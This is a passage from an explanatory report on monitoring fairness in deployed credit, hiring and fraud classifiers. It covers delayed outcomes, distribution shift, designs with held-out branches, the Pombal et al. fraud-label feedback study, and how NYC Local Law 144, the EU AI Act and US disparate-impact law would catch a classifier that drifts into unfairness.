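The lender in Eutopia trained on 200,000 rounds of simulated decisions. A real lender could not learn that way from its own applicants, so it would need an accurate simulator. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a developer who can simulate the population's response can find a nearly optimal model without any real-world trials. But credit records from a single lending policy are not enough to build such a simulator, and Palit and colleagues add that testing rules the lender expects to harm people would be unethical and could break fair-lending law.

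Researchers disagree about what to do instead. Jin and colleagues criticize several earlier methods, including Zezulka and Genin's, for requiring a fully known causal model of the population. Their own method does not need one, but it requires the population's sensitivity to be below a limit, and a lender that has seen the effects of only two or three models has little basis for assuming that either. ELF, the method of Weber and colleagues, uses recorded outcomes instead of a causal model, but relies on the assumption that the past resembles the future. A lender therefore has to choose which assumptions to accept. ELF's have the advantage that the lender can partly test them by checking whether later results match the method's estimates.

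Someone also has to choose the long-run aim. Weber and colleagues let the user choose the measure and the required level, and mention that the law might impose them on a bank. Palit and colleagues recommend reducing the wealth gap. Wyllie and colleagues doubt that any target can be neutral. They draw on algorithmic reparation, an approach that would deliberately favor groups that have suffered discrimination and in some cases abandon the automated system.

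In Eutopia, closing the wealth gap cost the lender about a third of its profit, while equalizing true positive rates cost less than 1 percent. A lender free to choose between these aims would have a strong reason to prefer the second, even though it barely changed the groups' wealth. That is an argument for letting a regulator or legislature decide, though either would face the same uncertainty about how people respond.

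## Detecting the failure after deployment

A lender or regulator that has chosen a fairness criterion may still be unable to tell whether a deployed classifier meets it. Some of the data needed to check are available immediately, some only after a year or more, and some never.

### What a lender can observe, and when

A lender knows immediately whom it accepted, but learns only later who repaid. The 2003 credit data counted defaults over 18 to 24 months. A lender that did the same for loans made in January 2026 would have its first complete results in July 2027 at the earliest, after the same classifier had made another year and a half of decisions.

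| Criterion | What the lender needs to know | When it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Whom it accepted in each group | At once |
| Predictive parity, positive predictions | Which borrowers repaid | After 18 to 24 months |
| Predictive parity, negative predictions | Which rejected applicants would have repaid | Usually never |
| Equal opportunity | Both of the above | Usually never |
| Equalized odds | Both of the above | Usually never |

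Employers can often find out sooner, since the median worker in Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study stayed 99 days. But they still don't learn how the people they turned away would have done.

For the criteria in the last three rows, a lender can at best calculate a range. In the original example, it accepted 500 of the 1,000 applicants in each group, and 400 of those 500 repaid. If it knows nothing about the 500 it rejected, the true positive rate could be anywhere from 0.44 (400/900) to 1. If it assumes that between 10 and 30 percent of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the range narrows to 0.73 to 0.89. The true rate is 0.80 in both groups, but even with the narrower range, the lender could not rule out a gap of 16 percentage points in either direction.

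Some rejected applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may record whether they repaid. These people are probably better risks than the other rejected applicants, so their records help only if the lender can correct for this difference.

### Early forecasts

The lender can also compare new applicants' files with old ones before anyone defaults. Suppose the four bands in group b, which began with 250 people each, now hold 170, 210, 290 and 330, from highest to lowest. The classifier still selects the top two bands, so the group's selection rate has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38 and demographic parity no longer holds.

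The effect on predictive parity depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, the PPV is (170 × 0.9 + 210 × 0.7) / 380, or 0.79, almost the same as before. Under label shift, with a base rate of 0.3, it is 0.63. The files are identical in both cases, but missed payments in the first few months could distinguish the two fairly early, because 21 percent of borrowers would be expected to default under covariate shift and 37 percent under label shift.

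A lender cannot detect a concept shift from the files alone. In the earlier example, the PPV dropped from 0.80 to 0.70 while the files stayed the same, so the lender would have discovered the drop only when borrowers stopped paying.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. With 1,000 applicants per group each month and a selection rate of one half, chance alone produces a gap of more than 4.4 points about one month in 20. A lender that investigated every such gap would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing had changed. To cut that chance to about 5 percent, it would have to ignore gaps below 6.4 points.

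### A widening gap does not reveal its cause

If the gap is real, the lender's decisions may have caused it, but a recession, a new competitor or a change in who lives nearby could also have caused it.

External changes alone can worsen demographic parity. Chen and colleagues showed this using 1,599,229 American Community Survey records from 2014 to 2018, covering all 50 states. Their classifiers used ten features, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and they compared the predictions for women and men.

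Chen and colleagues also tested which variables had shifted. Between years, the income variable had a divergence score of 0.1, while every feature scored below 0.01. Between states in the same year, race, sex, hours worked and type of employer shifted much more than income did. The shift between years therefore looked roughly like label shift, and the shift between states looked roughly like covariate shift. A company that trains a classifier in one state and deploys it in another a few years later may encounter both.

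An organization that had deployed such a classifier in 2014 couldn't have used a single before-and-after comparison to tell how much of the change came from the classifier and how much from the economy, because either one would widen the gap. It might have blamed one of them for the whole change.

### Designs that separate the causes

To isolate the effect of the classifier's decisions, an organization needs to estimate what would have happened without them. It can do this in several ways.

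**A randomly held-out group.** The lender picks some branches at random to keep deciding the old way. It runs the classifier on their applicants too, but doesn't show staff the results. Outside changes affect both sets of branches, so any systematic difference between them comes from the deployment. For example:

| | Gap in selection rates before | Gap a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches using the classifier | 1 point | 8 points | +7 |
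| Held-out branches | 1 point | 5 points | +4 |

Here the classifier's use widened the gap by about 3 points, and the other 4 would have appeared anyway.

The lender could hold out individual applicants from the classifier to measure how loans affect the people who receive them, though it would have to follow those people and score them again later. Holding out individuals would not measure strategic responses, since applicants who don't know which process they face will prepare for the classifier either way. To measure those responses, the lender has to hold out whole branches or regions.

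The comparison also needs a lot of data because it involves four selection rates, each with its own sampling error. With rates near one half, estimating the effect to within 3 percentage points takes about 4,300 applicants per group in each arm. If the lender randomizes by branch, it needs even more applicants, because those at the same branch tend to resemble each other.

In a **staggered introduction**, branches adopt the classifier at different times, ideally in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. This is easier to justify to staff and customers because every branch eventually gets the same system. But if the rollout takes six months and defaults take 18 months to appear, every branch will already be using the classifier by the time there are outcomes to compare.

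Branches that adopted early also make poor comparisons for those that adopt later. Suppose the classifier widens the gap by 2 points in its first year at a branch and by another 2 in its second. If one branch adopts it a year after another, the gap grows by 2 points at both over the next year, so comparing them would suggest that the classifier has no effect.

A regulator can compare the gap between groups in a lender's region with the gap in a region where nobody adopted the classifier. This requires no experiment, but it assumes that without the classifier, the gap would have changed by the same amount in both places. The assumption fails if the lender chose to deploy where its applicants were already changing. It also fails if rejected applicants cross into the comparison region and apply there.

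*Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (David Autor and David Scarborough, 2008) used the staggered introduction of a computerized test at a retail chain whose 1,363 stores had previously screened applicants informally. Minority applicants scored lower on the test, but its introduction had no measurable effect on minority hiring, and both minority and other hires stayed longer. Someone auditing only the test scores would have predicted a fall in minority hiring. The study measured the effect of the switch, but not whether applicants' later responses changed the test's error rates. Hoffman, Kahn and Li also used the staggered introduction of a test, but they measured how long workers stayed, not gaps between groups.

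### A bank that learns from its own mistakes

Even careful monitoring fails if the recorded outcomes are wrong. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues studied this in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), using more than 500,000 online account applications to a large retail bank, collected over eight months. About 1 percent were fraudulent. When a model wrongly flags a legitimate applicant as fraudulent (a false positive), the bank turns that person away. The researchers measured performance by the share of fraud a model caught when it flagged 5 percent of legitimate applicants, and fairness by how similar the false positive rates were across groups.

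The researchers introduced two problems into the data. In the first experiment, they created two equally sized groups with equal fraud rates, and added two features that made fraud easier to detect in one of them. The features worked in the training data but became useless in the test data, as if fraudsters had learned to avoid detection. Of the 50 models trained, the five that would have performed best without this adaptation became less accurate and less fair, and other models then did better on both measures. Those five had relied on the two features and neglected useful patterns in the rest of the data. A bank that chose its model using past data would have picked one of the five.

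The second experiment copied a common practice in fraud detection. When a bank blocks an application, it never finds out whether the applicant was honest, but it often records the case as fraud and trains the next model on it. This quickly corrupts the data. If 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, a model that flags 5 percent of legitimate applicants and half of the fraudsters blocks 495 honest people and 50 fraudsters. The other 50 fraudsters are discovered later. The bank's records then contain 595 cases labeled as fraud, 83 percent of which involve honest applicants.

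Pombal and colleagues repeated this over four rounds, each a month after the last. The bank set its cutoff to flag 5 percent of apparently legitimate applicants, and the rate in its own records stayed at 5 percent. But the actual false positive rate rose with each round of bad labels. Among older applicants it went from 8 to 30 percent, and the gap between older and younger applicants widened.

Even with a separate cutoff for each age group, set so that their false positive rates matched in the bank's records, the true rates tended to drift apart. Discarding older training data brought the recorded and true rates closer together but seemed to widen the gap between age groups.

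The first experiment shows only that such a failure can happen, because the researchers invented the groups and the fraudsters' response. They note that a different shift could have done more or less damage. The second experiment is more realistic because it used real applications and a labeling method that banks use. It suggests that a bank should separate blocked applications from confirmed fraud before monitoring fairness.

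### What the rules would catch

Few organizations will run experiments like these unless someone requires them to. The table compares how four rules would deal with a frozen classifier that was fair at first but became unfair.

| Rule | What it examines | A later gap in selection rates | A later gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Selection rates, once a year | Yes, but possibly late and diluted | No |
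| EU AI Act, Article 15 on feedback loops | Design of systems that continue to learn | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Whatever the provider's monitoring plan covers | Only if the plan includes it | Only if the plan includes it and outcomes exist |
| US disparate-impact law | Effects of actual lending decisions | Yes, if someone brings a case | Not reliably |

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, dividing each category's rate by the highest one. The employer must publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

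In the label-shift example, the ratio would fall from 1 to 0.38/0.50, or 0.76. But if the shift happened nine months into the audit year, group b's average rate for the year would be 47 percent and the ratio would be 0.94. An audit of selection rates would miss the concept-shift example, because both groups' rates stay at 50 percent. It would also miss Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium, in which hiring rates are equal but far fewer of the people hired from one group are qualified. If discouraged applicants stop applying, the audit can even make a worsening situation look like an improvement, as in the earlier example where departures raised group b's selection rate to 67 percent.

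The European Union's AI Act classes hiring tools and credit scoring as high-risk, but not systems for detecting financial fraud. The main requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that would help companies comply. As of October 2026, only one of these standards, on quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliament's updated *AI Act* timeline (2025).

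The amended Act exempts systems already in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly. A lender could therefore deploy a classifier in 2026, never alter it and remain exempt even if its applicants changed greatly. If retraining counts as a significant change, a lender that retrained to restore fairness would take on duties it could avoid by leaving the classifier unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

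The Act's clearest reference to feedback is in Article 15, which requires developers to reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). This requirement covers only systems that "continue to learn" after release, so it does not apply to a frozen classifier. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). Checking for this consistency would not reveal the failure in the label-shift example, where the classifier remains exactly 80 percent accurate in both groups while a 12-point gap in selection rates opens.

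Article 72 is more promising. According to the European Commission's page for *Article 72*, the provider of a high-risk system must collect data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. These include measures against bias, but Article 72 specifies no fairness criterion and no schedule. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans. The provider may also be a software company that learns who repaid a loan or succeeded in a job only if its customers share that information.

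Monitoring by group also requires knowing people's groups, and European law restricts the use of data on characteristics such as ethnicity. The 2026 regulation lets providers and users of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It specifically mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which describes the feedback in this field well. However, it states that it does not oblige users to look for bias. Users who process the data must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, so a lender would need a retention period long enough for defaults to appear.

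In the United States, under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lending policy can be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group, even if the lender applies the same rule to everyone and intends no harm. Because the test is based on effects, it could catch a gap that opened years after deployment. However, it isn't applied on a fixed schedule, and someone has to notice the gap and bring a case.

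Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact claims. The Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had already taken the same position and rewritten Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It later withdrew its 2020 guidance on special credit programs for underserved communities, calling it outdated after the rewrite, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. A lender that finds a gap and wants to close it with such a program now has less official advice on how to do so.

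On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued the CFPB over the new rule, which removes or narrows three protections in Regulation B. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the case as the second against the rule.

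Without the disparate impact test, the main remaining test is whether a lender treats people differently because of their group. A frozen classifier that ignores group membership and applies one cutoff to everyone would normally pass, even if the groups' approval rates had moved far apart since deployment.
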